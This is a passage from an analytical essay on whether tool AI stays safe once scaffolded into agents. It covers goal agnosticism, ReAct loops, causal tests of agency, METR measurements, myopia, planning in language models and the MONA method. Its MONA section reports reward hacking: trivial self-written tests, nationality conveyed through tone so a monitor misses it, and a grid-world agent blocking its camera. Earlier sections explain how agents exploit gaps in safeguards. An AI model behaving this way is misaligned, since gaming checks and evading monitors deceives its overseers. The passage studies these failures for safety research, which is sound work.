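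The objection assumes that extra computing power makes an output-trained system more agentic. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* claims the opposite for Scientist AI, arguing that its training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power brings the system closer to the correct probabilities and makes it safer. If that is right, the second method can use five units or fifty without losing its advantage. Douglas's worry about rival models of the world applies here too, because a system can approach the best solution on its training data while its answers to questions the data don't settle could still vary. The objection also does not apply where people are willing to accept a less capable system.

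### A model without goals in a system that has them

Even a model from the safe end of the spectrum can end up inside an agent. The pseudonymous writer porby gives a name, "goal agnosticism", to the property that the model keeps when this happens, and defines it in two parts in an *FAQ*:

1. A random sample of the system's behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that has preferences about the outside world and resists correction.
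2. Nobody can properly describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning preferences that it holds whatever its input. Its only preferences concern which output should follow which input.

Porby explains the need for both parts with two imaginary machines: InertBot, which does nothing, and DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. A box that contains both and has a switch to choose between them meets the second condition, because its goals depend on the switch. It fails the first, because half of its settings are disastrous. A language model is more like a switch with 10^500 positions (porby's number is illustrative), only one of which is DevilBot. Finding that position would take effort, while useful positions are easy to find because an ordinary conversation supplies so much context.

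On this view, a language model is distinct from the character it plays. If the prompt calls for a brilliant chess player, it makes sense to say that the character wants to win, but the model is still predicting what text is likely to come next. Porby contrasts such a model with a machine of unlimited power that searches for whatever actions minimise its chance of losing at chess, with no other considerations. Both would beat a human. The machine might also wreck the world to make sure of the result, while the predictor would by default just play good chess, because that is what its training data and prompt imply.

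Porby admits that someone with the same unlimited power could get the predictor to produce the world-wrecking sequence too. A goal-agnostic system is not intrinsically safe, and once someone switches on DevilBot, it probably won't let anyone switch it off. The predictor differs in that people "can make it do bad things", whereas the other machine pursues them unprompted.

Even inside an agent, a model with no goals in the world has no motive to hide how it works, so researchers who study its internal calculations have a better chance of understanding them. Porby says this holds only if training never acts directly on the model's internal representations and nobody feeds a deceptive character's behaviour back into training. But a model that doesn't care what happens also has no reason of its own to check a plan for accidents, so the people and programs around it have to do the checking.

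Defenders of the guarantees must therefore make a second concession, that a scaffold could turn a tool into a dangerous agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a bad actor could turn Scientist AI into an agent with a loop much like Tallinn's "master" program, which would also feed back the results of each action. The commenter who defended oracles agreed that such a loop could in principle produce dangerous agency, just as long-horizon reinforcement learning can. The model may remain goal-agnostic throughout, but that would not prevent the system as a whole from harming people.

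Porby was about 70% confident that designs of roughly this kind could deliver strongly superhuman abilities in a useful form, and that industry would drift towards them because strong optimisers with badly specified goals are useless as well as dangerous. The claim about abilities is a personal estimate with little testing behind it. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, a contest entry on using predictors to build AI that accepts correction, outlined some possible tests, but its author had not completed them by the deadline. The claim about industry looks doubtful, given that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on general-purpose agents.

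### What a failed safeguard proves

Self-fulfilling forecasts and scaffolds show that the guarantees of tool AI could fail, but not that they were worthless. Suppose people in an office prop open a fire door one day in five. Nobody should rely on that door alone, and the building's owner should not advertise it as complete protection against fire, but removing it would leave the corridor open every day. If q is the chance of harm without a safeguard and p the chance with it, a single failure proves only that p is greater than zero. The value of the safeguard is q − p, which can't be calculated from a list of failures.

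A safeguard with a high success rate can still prevent little harm. Imagine 100 incidents, of which 95 would each do 1 unit of harm and five would each do 1,000, for a total of 5,095. A safeguard that stops every small incident and none of the large ones succeeds 95% of the time but prevents less than 2% of the harm. One that stops 60% of each kind fails far more often but prevents 3,057 units. Douglas's complaint that Scientist AI's protections would fail at superhuman levels of ability raises the same problem, because the largest harms would come from systems at those levels. If he is right, a good record with today's tools is weak evidence about the cases that worried Karnofsky's critics.

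The value of an imperfect precaution also depends on whether anything is searching for its gaps. If one door in a hundred is unlocked, a person who tries one at random will usually find it locked, but a burglar who tries them all will get in. The criterion argument matters because of this difference. Leaky precautions are worth having against an oracle that doesn't adjust its answers to them, but the same leak may make them nearly useless against an agent that selects its outputs to get past them.

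People can also exploit a model's rare failures, and so can a scaffold that nobody built with bad intentions. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts, a person who asks one question will almost certainly not see it, but a program that asks a thousand times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. If the program keeps whichever answer best advances its goal, it may well keep the dangerous one.

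## Whether agency belongs to the model or to the system around it

A program that asks a model the same question a thousand times and keeps the most useful answer is already a simple scaffold. Sceptics of tool AI say the whole system is an agent, while defenders say the model inside it is still only a predictor. These descriptions can both be accurate, so the dispute is partly about whether to assess the model or the whole system. It is also partly a factual dispute about how much the scaffold adds to what the system can do.

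### One turn of the loop

Many scaffolds follow a pattern known as ReAct. The model proposes an action in text, ordinary code carries it out, and the result goes into the next prompt. A minimal version looks like this:

```
1   goal = what the user typed
2   log = empty
3   repeat at most 20 times:
4       prompt = instructions + list of tools + goal + log
5       reply = model(prompt)
6       if reply contains "finished": stop
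7       action = the command found in reply
8       if action is on the permitted list: result = run(action)
9       otherwise: result = "not permitted"
10      add reply and result to log
```

Say a user asks for a hotel near the station for under £100 and wants the address by email. The code puts this request into a prompt with descriptions of a search tool and an email tool. The model outputs a line of reasoning and a command to search for hotels. The code runs the search and adds the results to the log. On the second turn, the model reads those results and outputs a command to send the email. On the third, it reads that the email has been sent and outputs "finished".

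| Step | What the model supplies | What the code supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nothing | Takes the user's words and repeats them in every prompt |
| Prompt | Nothing | Combines the goal with instructions, tools and the log |
| Proposed action | Reasoning and a command, as text | Finds the command in the text |
| Execution | Nothing | Checks permission and runs the tool |
| Observation | Nothing | Adds the result to the log |
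| Repeat | Nothing | Calls the model again |
| Stop | The word "finished" | Ends the loop, at that word or at the limit |

The code fills most of the table, but it can't choose a hotel. If a random text generator replaced the model in line 5, the loop would run 20 times and achieve nothing. The model can write a valid command to send an email, but without line 8 the command would never run.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) names the boundary between the two columns after Descartes's division of mind from body. It argues that control is easier to inspect and limit when it sits in the code. Everything the model contributes has to cross the boundary as text, so developers can log it, withhold tools, run commands in a sealed environment and cap the number of calls without retraining the model.

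How much protection this gives depends on the line of code. The limit in line 3 holds whatever the model writes, while line 6 relies on the model to recognise when the job is done. The permitted list in line 8 rules out very little if it includes a tool that can run any command on a computer. The log can also look more informative than it is, because *The Cartesian Cut* warns that the reasoning a model writes down may not faithfully describe the calculation that produced its action.

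### Moving control in or out

The same paper compares three designs by where they put control. In **bounded services**, people and institutions keep the authority to act, and the model only plans, forecasts or checks. Drexler's services and Scientist AI are examples. The scaffolded loop above is a **Cartesian agent**, in which a trained model proposes actions and hand-written code decides how to run them. **Integrated agents** learn much more of the process, including what to remember, when to look for information and when to stop.

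In the hotel example, a bounded service lists three hotels and leaves the user to write to one. An integrated agent might do the whole job without an identifiable permitted list or stopping rule in its code. It could handle surprises better, because training would have adjusted how it uses memory and when it stops to the results of its own actions, but it would be harder to audit. Scaffolded agents are easier to build and adjust, but small changes to a prompt or the log format can alter their behaviour a great deal.

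A loop reveals little about the model inside it. Developers can put either a pure text predictor or a model trained with rewards for completing tasks in line 5 without changing the other nine lines. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* expects the second kind of model to take over work from the code. A model rewarded over long sequences of tool calls learns its own habits for choosing tools, recovering from errors and deciding when to finish. Companies may also sell the model and scaffold as a single product, so customers never see the boundary between them.

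The permitted list would still restrict what such a system can do, but it would not determine what the model tries to do within those restrictions or whether it looks for gaps in them. The shift from tools to agents can therefore happen with little change to the code, and it gives up some of the control that people could inspect by reading the code line by line.

### A causal test and three route planners

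Identifying which part of a system is the agent requires a definition that applies to parts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt how it acts if its actions influenced the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse that chooses to go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

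pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now let the ice get worse, so that p falls to 0.25. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice goes left in order to slip right. A mouse with a mere habit of going right would carry on as before.

A thermostat fails the test, like the mouse with the habit. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on as the temperature drops. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together pass the test.

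The formal version of the test adds the condition that the system should stop adapting if its output no longer had any effects. This separates a system that responds for the sake of a result from one that would respond anyway.

The test gives different results for three route planners that use the same three roads. The true journey times on roads A, B and C are 40, 48 and 55 minutes.

The first planner only displays the roads, fastest first. If traffic builds up on road A, the order changes, but only because a fixed rule is applied to new data, as when a thermostat responds to a new temperature. The test requires a change in how the display affects drivers. If drivers who dislike crowds start taking whichever road is listed second, the planner still lists A, B, C, and those drivers spend 48 minutes on road B. Nothing in the software adapts. A programmer may change the order if the drivers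 complain, but then it is the programmer who adapts.

The second planner steers a car and runs in a loop that requests a new route every minute until the car arrives. A bridge on road A has closed, but the map doesn't show it. If the loop passes on only the car's position, the system keeps sending the car back to the bridge, replanning without adapting. If the programmer adds a log and code that marks a road as blocked after a failed crossing, the next request produces a route along road B. The route-finding model is identical in both versions, so the adaptation comes from the log and the code that uses it. The division is less clear with a language model in the loop, because the code stores the record of the failure while the model works out how to respond to it.

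The company retrains the third planner every month, rewarding it when drivers arrive early. Once drivers start taking the second road on the list, they arrive in 40 minutes if the order is B, A, C and in 48 if it is A, B, C. Retraining therefore favours listing the slower road first, although no programmer asked for that. Within any one month the model is frozen and would fail the test, but the model and its retraining together pass it. Unlike a truthful oracle's answers, the list now depends on how its readers respond.

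Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. By their definition, the training process is generally an agent, but the frozen network it produces is not. They argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. A model's training history therefore matters too, and a defender of tool AI can't show that the model is a harmless predictor just by pointing out that it no longer changes.

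Two of their worked cases show how drawing the boundary in the wrong place can mislead an analyst. The first concerns an earlier proposal to reward a recommender system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks, so that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers commonly build such user models from past clicks. If people start to react differently to recommended content, the predicted clicks change and the recommendations change too, so the system adapts to its own influence on people. A diagram of the deployed system looks the same whether or not the user model came from such data.

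The second case is actor-critic, an arrangement in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring and is scored on its accuracy. The actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. Together they steer the system towards reward, even though the critic only predicts and the actor only follows its ratings. An analyst who treats only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world. Douglas's chess classifier, relabelled as a player, works in much the same way.

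Both cases support the sceptics' view that assessing the model alone is not enough. But the test also counts against the stronger sceptical claim that every source of advice is an agent, because neither a printed atlas nor the planner that only displays a list adapts to anything its users do.

The verdict does depend on how the analyst describes the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that researchers can write essentially the same causal model with or without separate variables for a system's rules, and that the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent in only one version. The second route planner has this problem. Its rule changes after the failed crossing if the log is treated as part of the rule. But if the log is treated as an input, the rule was always "avoid roads marked as blocked", and the planner has not adapted. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also calls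 the algorithm theoretical rather than practical. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends the point to every system, arguing that whether something is an agent depends on arbitrary choices, such as where to draw the line between it and its environment. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system.

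That worry seems overstated for tool AI. A seated passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and both are facts. Similarly, the route-finding model alone does not adapt, but the model together with its log does. Which of these facts matters for safety depends on which arrangement people will run.

### Agency as something people attribute

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle rejected the question of where agency is located. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argued that people attribute agency to one another and to machines in particular situations, partly to settle who has to answer for what happened. On this view, agency is not a property inside an individual system, and a system can't have more or less of it. In one experiment they cite, some people came to regard a chatbot as an agent and others did not, although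 the technology was the same.

Their account has two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers the ability to control behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, and can recognise rights and duties connected with it. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six included control and purposeful design, but only one included any form of accountability.

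If they are right, both sides in the tool AI debate have to rephrase their claims. One side says that tools in use already have most of the agency that agents have, and the other replies that they have much less. Both are treating agency as an amount. Claims about expected harm are unaffected, because people can compare how much damage two systems are likely to do without measuring agency.

Timaite and Castelle also warn that talk of increasingly agentic AI could help companies shift blame onto their networks. Splitting a system into model and scaffold gives companies a similar way to shift blame. If the hotel program emails a customer's home address to a stranger, the model's developer can say that the model only produced text, and the firm that wrote the loop can say that the model chose the action. Each is right about its own part, but the customer has nobody to hold responsible.

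The relational view is less useful for explaining what a system will do. A loop that deletes a folder does so whether or not onlookers call the loop an agent, and the third route planner learns to put the slower road first even if nobody notices. It is better to read Timaite and Castelle as describing how people assign responsibility than as refuting the causal test.

A more practical way to avoid a single scale of agency is to list what a system may change while it is running. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define agency as this kind of authority and arrange it in five levels:

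1. The system follows fixed rules.
2. It adjusts its own settings or memory.
3. It chooses among tools or strategies.
4. It rearranges its own workflow.
5. It revises its goals.

Eslami and Yu separate agency from autonomy, which they define as running without outside intervention. A planner that steers a car by fixed rules can be fully autonomous and have no agency in their sense, while one that may change the destination has the highest level of agency. They also point out that adjusting settings and switching strategies can each be stable alone but unstable in combination. Testing a model and its scaffold separately may therefore miss a fault that appears only when the two run together.

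### How much a scaffold adds

How capable a predictor becomes once someone puts it in a loop has to be measured and can't be settled by definition. The most widely used measurements of AI agents come from METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems complete long tasks on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, timed by how long human experts need, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time.

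*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, about 60 times as long. The confidence intervals are wide (1.6 to 6.9 minutes and 117 to 480 minutes) but far from overlapping.

These figures don't show how much the scaffold contributed, because scale, training and scaffold can all change from one model to the next and METR reports only the combined result. METR also ran the early GPT-4 on older testing software than it used for GPT-5. The horizon also measures success at software tasks, which a system could do well on without adapting in the way Kenton and colleagues require.

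Comparisons that keep the model fixed are more informative. In the same January 2026 release, METR ran five models on the same tasks under its old and new testing software, which used somewhat different scaffolds. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes under one and 6 under the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164 minutes. No model's horizon changed by much more than a factor of 1.5, and some of the change was due to chance.

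About two weeks later, METR (2026) published a test of whether commercial scaffolds do better than its own. For Claude Opus 4.5, it compared ReAct with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which can start helper agents to search code or plan. For GPT-5, it compared its Triframe scaffold with OpenAI's Codex, a simple loop with better editing tools. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. METR repeatedly resampled its results, and Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, while Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

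The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR also suspected that Claude Code needed a larger computing budget, but quadrupling it barely changed the result.

An older experiment varied training and scaffold separately. METR (2024) gave versions of GPT-4 a set of 195 fairly easy tasks, such as fixing a server or answering a question with the help of a web search. With a basic scaffold that had a short prompt and could run commands and Python code, the raw text predictor succeeded on about 5% of tasks. OpenAI's June 2023 release, which had received further training, succeeded on about 30%. METR then kept that release and improved the scaffold. The most elaborate version added more tools, generated eight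 possible actions at every step and chose the one that a separately trained model rated highest. With this scaffold, the release succeeded on 38% of tasks, a gain of 8 points that was not statistically significant.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training after text prediction | Size of model, basic scaffold | 5% to 30% |
| Scaffold, from basic to most elaborate | Trained model | 30% to 38% |

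METR may have overestimated the first gap, because it spent only a day or two adapting its prompt to the raw predictor, and underestimated the second, because it tried only some of the available techniques. Both rows also compare one working scaffold with another, so they show only what a better scaffold adds to a basic one. A model needs at least a basic scaffold to act rather than just produce text. With no loop at all, no model could have repaired a server unless a person copied its commands across by hand, thereby acting as the loop.

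Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects in results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models under different scaffolds. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. After they accounted for price and type of test, the choice of scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in accuracy than the choice of model. Some scaffolds helped one model and hurt another.

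The data from Gundlach and colleagues also have weaknesses. Most comparisons use the same general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and many of the specialised scaffolds ran on only one type of test, so their advantage may not carry over to other work. The findings need not contradict METR's. METR gave its agents generous budgets, so efficiency mattered little, whereas Gundlach and colleagues counted the cost of every result. A good scaffold may make a given level of performance far cheaper to reach without raising the maximum much, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

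Even so, cost matters for safety, because people can afford more attempts at a task when the loop is cheap to run. Testing is also harder because a model's performance depends on its scaffold. A developer may test a model in an unsuitable scaffold and release it as a modest tool, and someone else may then build a better scaffold and find abilities that the tests missed.

The 5% result is the best evidence here for the defenders, since it suggests that running a pure text predictor in a loop produced a weak agent. The 30% result favours the sceptics, because the model was OpenAI's ordinary commercial release and needed only a short prompt and two ways to run code to become a passable agent.

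## Whether tools disregarded the long term

People use "myopia" for at least four different facts about a system. This ambiguity complicates an explanation that would suit defenders of tool AI, which is that METR's raw text predictor made a weak agent because training had never rewarded it for anything beyond the next word.

### Four meanings of myopia

- **Token-by-token loss.** Training scores each token (a word or piece of a word) separately and adds up the scores.
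- **No memory.** The model keeps nothing from one query to the next.
- **No credit beyond the episode.** An episode is one self-contained stretch of training, such as a document, a conversation or a game. Nothing that happens after it ends affects the score.
- **No incentive to shape future data.** The system can't improve its results by changing the people or the world that its later inputs come from.

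A system can disregard the long term in one sense but not in another. A chess program that learns from wins and losses may keep no record of a game after it ends, but within a game its training credits an early sacrifice for a checkmate 40 moves later. A weather program might keep a log of every forecast, yet be scored each day only on that day's forecast. A news recommender may be trained only to predict the next click, but its accuracy still rises if the readers it finds hard to predict leave.

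Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth Oracle receives no reward for anything that happens after the episode. In language models, the most obvious candidate for a myopic objective is the token-by-token loss, but it is less myopic than it sounds.

### How later words train earlier calculations

At each position in a text, a language model calculates a set of internal values and uses them to predict the next token. A mechanism called attention makes those values available to the calculations at later positions, so what the model calculates at the fifth word can help it predict the sixtieth word as well as the sixth.

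Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss over the whole text. For a text with three predictions, let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ be the losses, and suppose for simplicity that each position has its own weights. The adjustment to the weights at position 1, written θ₁, depends on

∂ℓ₁/∂θ₁ + ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁ + ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁

The first term improves the prediction at position 1. The other two train position 1 to compute information that later positions can use. Real models share one set of weights across all positions, but the sum still includes these two terms.

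Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much the extra terms matter. A model might calculate something useless now because it will help later, which they called pre-caching. Or the calculations that help now might also happen to help later, which they called breadcrumbs. To tell these apart, they trained some models without the extra terms and compared their losses with those of ordinary models.

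The first experiment used an artificial task in which pre-caching was clearly useful. A small network read a series of random numbers and usually had to repeat the current one. With probability p, it instead had to add up a sine function of each of the ten previous numbers. It is hard for a two-layer network to calculate ten sines at once, but easy to calculate one at every step and add them up later. With p at 0.01, each sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The ordinary network calculated it anyway and reached a loss of 0.096, while the network without the extra terms reached 1.10. Always answering zero would have given a loss of 1.26.

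The difference was much smaller on ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million short passages. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, which leaves out the extra terms. A version with no access to earlier words scored 5.33. The myopic version therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which means that most of what this small model passed forward was breadcrumbs.

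Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap widened with size. They started from models that had already gone through ordinary training, so part of the wider gap may reflect how much a larger model had to unlearn.

### Planned rhymes

A year later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found planning in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they studied how it completes a rhyming couplet. They built a more readable copy of the model out of "features", internal signals that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features led to each word. They then checked the result by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

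The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the second line, which set up a comparison that could end with an animal. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different lead-in to suit "habit". The intervention worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted a planned word of their own, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

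Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead or their method had missed the planning. They also estimated that their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The couplet therefore shows that the model sometimes plans ahead, but not how often.

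Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained on more than text prediction, so its planning might have come from a later stage of training. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) compared the raw and instruction-trained versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Instruction training refined planning that the raw model already did. On the poem task, however, Gemma improvised, and on programming problems it switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next.

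Model size seems to explain some of this. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. A model about to write "accountant" has to choose "an" rather than "a" one word earlier, and the larger models were better at such choices. But even they seldom planned far ahead on couplets. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also finds that information about the rhyme appears at the line break as models get larger. Size can't be the whole explanation, though. *What's the plan?* (2026) identifies similar features for words rhyming with "night" in two models of nearly the same size, and the feature is active at the line break in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

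How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports short planning horizons on one artificial task and longer ones on another that required looking ahead, even with plain next-token training.

This planning extends only to the text, not to the world. A model that trains on an existing poem can lower its loss by preparing for "rabbit", but not by getting the poet to choose an easier rhyme. An agent could also use the skill of choosing an ending and working backwards from it, but here the training applies that skill only to finishing a text. The token-by-token loss therefore doesn't make a model strictly myopic, but training still gives no credit for anything that happens after the text ends.

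### A bait that only selection takes

A system can also gain from changing its future inputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two small tests of whether supposedly myopic learners would do this. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. An incentive to cause such a change is "hidden" if the learner does not act on it.

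In the prediction test, a learner guesses two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. One number, the bait, has a variance of 1. If the learner guesses above 0.5 for the bait, the other number's variance falls from σ² to zero at the next step, which makes that number perfectly predictable.

The score is the squared error. A guess of c for the bait has an expected error of 1 + c², so moving from zero to just above 0.5 costs about 0.25. Whether that pays depends on σ²:

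| Guess for the bait | Expected error on the bait now | Expected error on the other number next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | σ² | 1 + σ² |
| Just above 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

Taking the bait lowers the total error over time whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, for example, the total falls from 2 to 1.25. But gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, only reduces the error the learner has just made. That error is smallest when the guess is zero, so gradient descent pulls the guess back to zero and the learner doesn't take the bait.

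Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trains by gradient descent on its current error. But a learner whose guess is above 0.5 faces an easier problem and gets a better score, so the selection step copies it. They call the ordinary training the inner loop and the selection the outer loop.

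The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises an agent's reward by 0.5 in the present round but lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents on the present reward only, so a myopic agent should defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it means the agent is giving up present reward to get more later.

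The learners almost never failed either test without selection, but with it they often failed when the population was large, and more often when the intervals were short. To check whether the cause was specific to population-based training, Krueger and colleagues tried an outer loop that used reinforcement learning to maximise total reward over each interval. This loop also produced cooperation, but only when an interval lasted more than one round.

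Population-based training produced cooperation even when selection took place after every round, so a longer time horizon can't explain it. Suppose five agents are cooperating and one switches to defection. It earns 0.5 in that round, so selection copies it over a cooperator. In the next round, the copy also earns 0.5, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −0.5. In the round after that, both defectors earn −0.5 because each defected the round before, the cooperators earn 0, and selection starts to replace the defectors. Selection uses only current rewards, but it favors cooperators because an agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, which raises its current reward.

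The same correlation can mislead a learner without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and again set it to count only the present reward. Ten of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. This happened only when the experimenters gave them a particular false memory and starting position; otherwise, the agents always learned to defect.

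### Swapping environments, and a simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours the one that made the sacrifice. Failures in both tests fell almost to the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten with one-round intervals, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also left no Q-learning agent cooperating most of the time.

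The remedy did not work in their most realistic experiment, a simulated news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in that type, and readers who liked what they saw used the service more. A small network learned to predict which article each reader would click. Every ten steps, the outer loop selected among 20 such networks for accuracy.

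Selection made the networks accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests shift faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, typically ending with a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. Readers also changed without selection, because Krueger and colleagues had built the simulation that way. Selection increased the change only in networks that were more than 60% accurate, and reduced it in less accurate ones. The results also depended on the mix of readers changing faster than their interests.

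Context swapping made no noticeable difference to the shift under selection, and without selection it slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues thought it unsuitable here because the copies came to have different readers. A network that predicts one copy well may then predict the other badly.

### Developers as the outer loop

Few companies run population-based training on their customers, but developers select models in other ways. They choose which checkpoint (a saved version from partway through training) to release. They run A/B tests, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. They also retrain models on data from users of the previous version.

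Choosing a checkpoint by its score on a fixed set of questions does not reward a model for shaping future data, since the questions stay the same whatever the model answers. In an A/B test on live users, however, the model's answers can affect what users do later. Suppose one version of a chatbot ends its answers with an open question, and 4% more of its users return the next day. If the company keeps that version because more users return, it selects for a long-term effect, as the route-planner company did.

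Retraining works more indirectly. If people adopt phrases that a chatbot uses often, the next version trains on text that is easier to predict. Training does not reward the old version for this, so retraining alone does not select for models that make people more predictable. But if the company compares several model families, each trained on data from its own users, the family that makes its users more predictable will appear to perform better.

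The experiments give some reason to doubt that this kind of selection is strong. Population-based training needed large populations and short intervals, while a company may compare a handful of versions every few months. But companies can measure long-term effects directly, so selecting for those effects is easier than in tests that scored only the last step. A company could imitate context swapping by moving users between versions every day, but then it could not tell which version kept them coming back.

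Krueger and colleagues showed that selection can undo myopia, but they did not measure how much this happens in commercial products. Measuring it would require choosing models from the same set of candidates, some by fixed tests and others by live user behaviour, and comparing how the two groups affect users over several months. Training directly on users' approval more obviously rewards a model for its effect on people, but it is mainly relevant to outcome indifference.

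### Building myopia in

If myopia does not come free with a method of training, developers might add it deliberately. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to do this for agents that learn by reinforcement. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for all the rewards that follow it, while MONA credits it only for

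immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but the foresight has to come from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, under their causal model of the training, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

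The method was tested on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by doing something its designers would not want. It targets hacks that need several steps, such as weakening a test before taking it.

A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. When trained with MONA, the model got a lower measured score, but its code did better on good tests it had not seen.

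In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a model summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary alone. They arranged the data so that an applicant's cash flow indicated the right answer 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. For two applicants with the same income and expenses, it described the Welsh one's finances favourably and warned that the English one had "very little disposable income". A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never penalised it. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

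In a simple grid world, an agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera was supposed to end the task after one block. The agent learned to block the camera's view and push in both blocks when its horizon was long enough, but not with MONA's one-step horizon.

The protection depends on approval not being based on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the agent soon learned to signal nationality to that copy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which returns to the grid world, treats the choice of approval as an open problem because the more approval depends on outcomes, the closer MONA may come to ordinary reinforcement learning.

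MONA also reduces performance. Almost by definition, it earns less measured reward than ordinary training, and it can't teach a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues doubted, for example, that it could produce a move like "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Their three environments are too simple to show how much performance a commercial model would lose. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and preferred better monitoring. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take one step either, such as flattering the user or writing code that just lists the expected answers.

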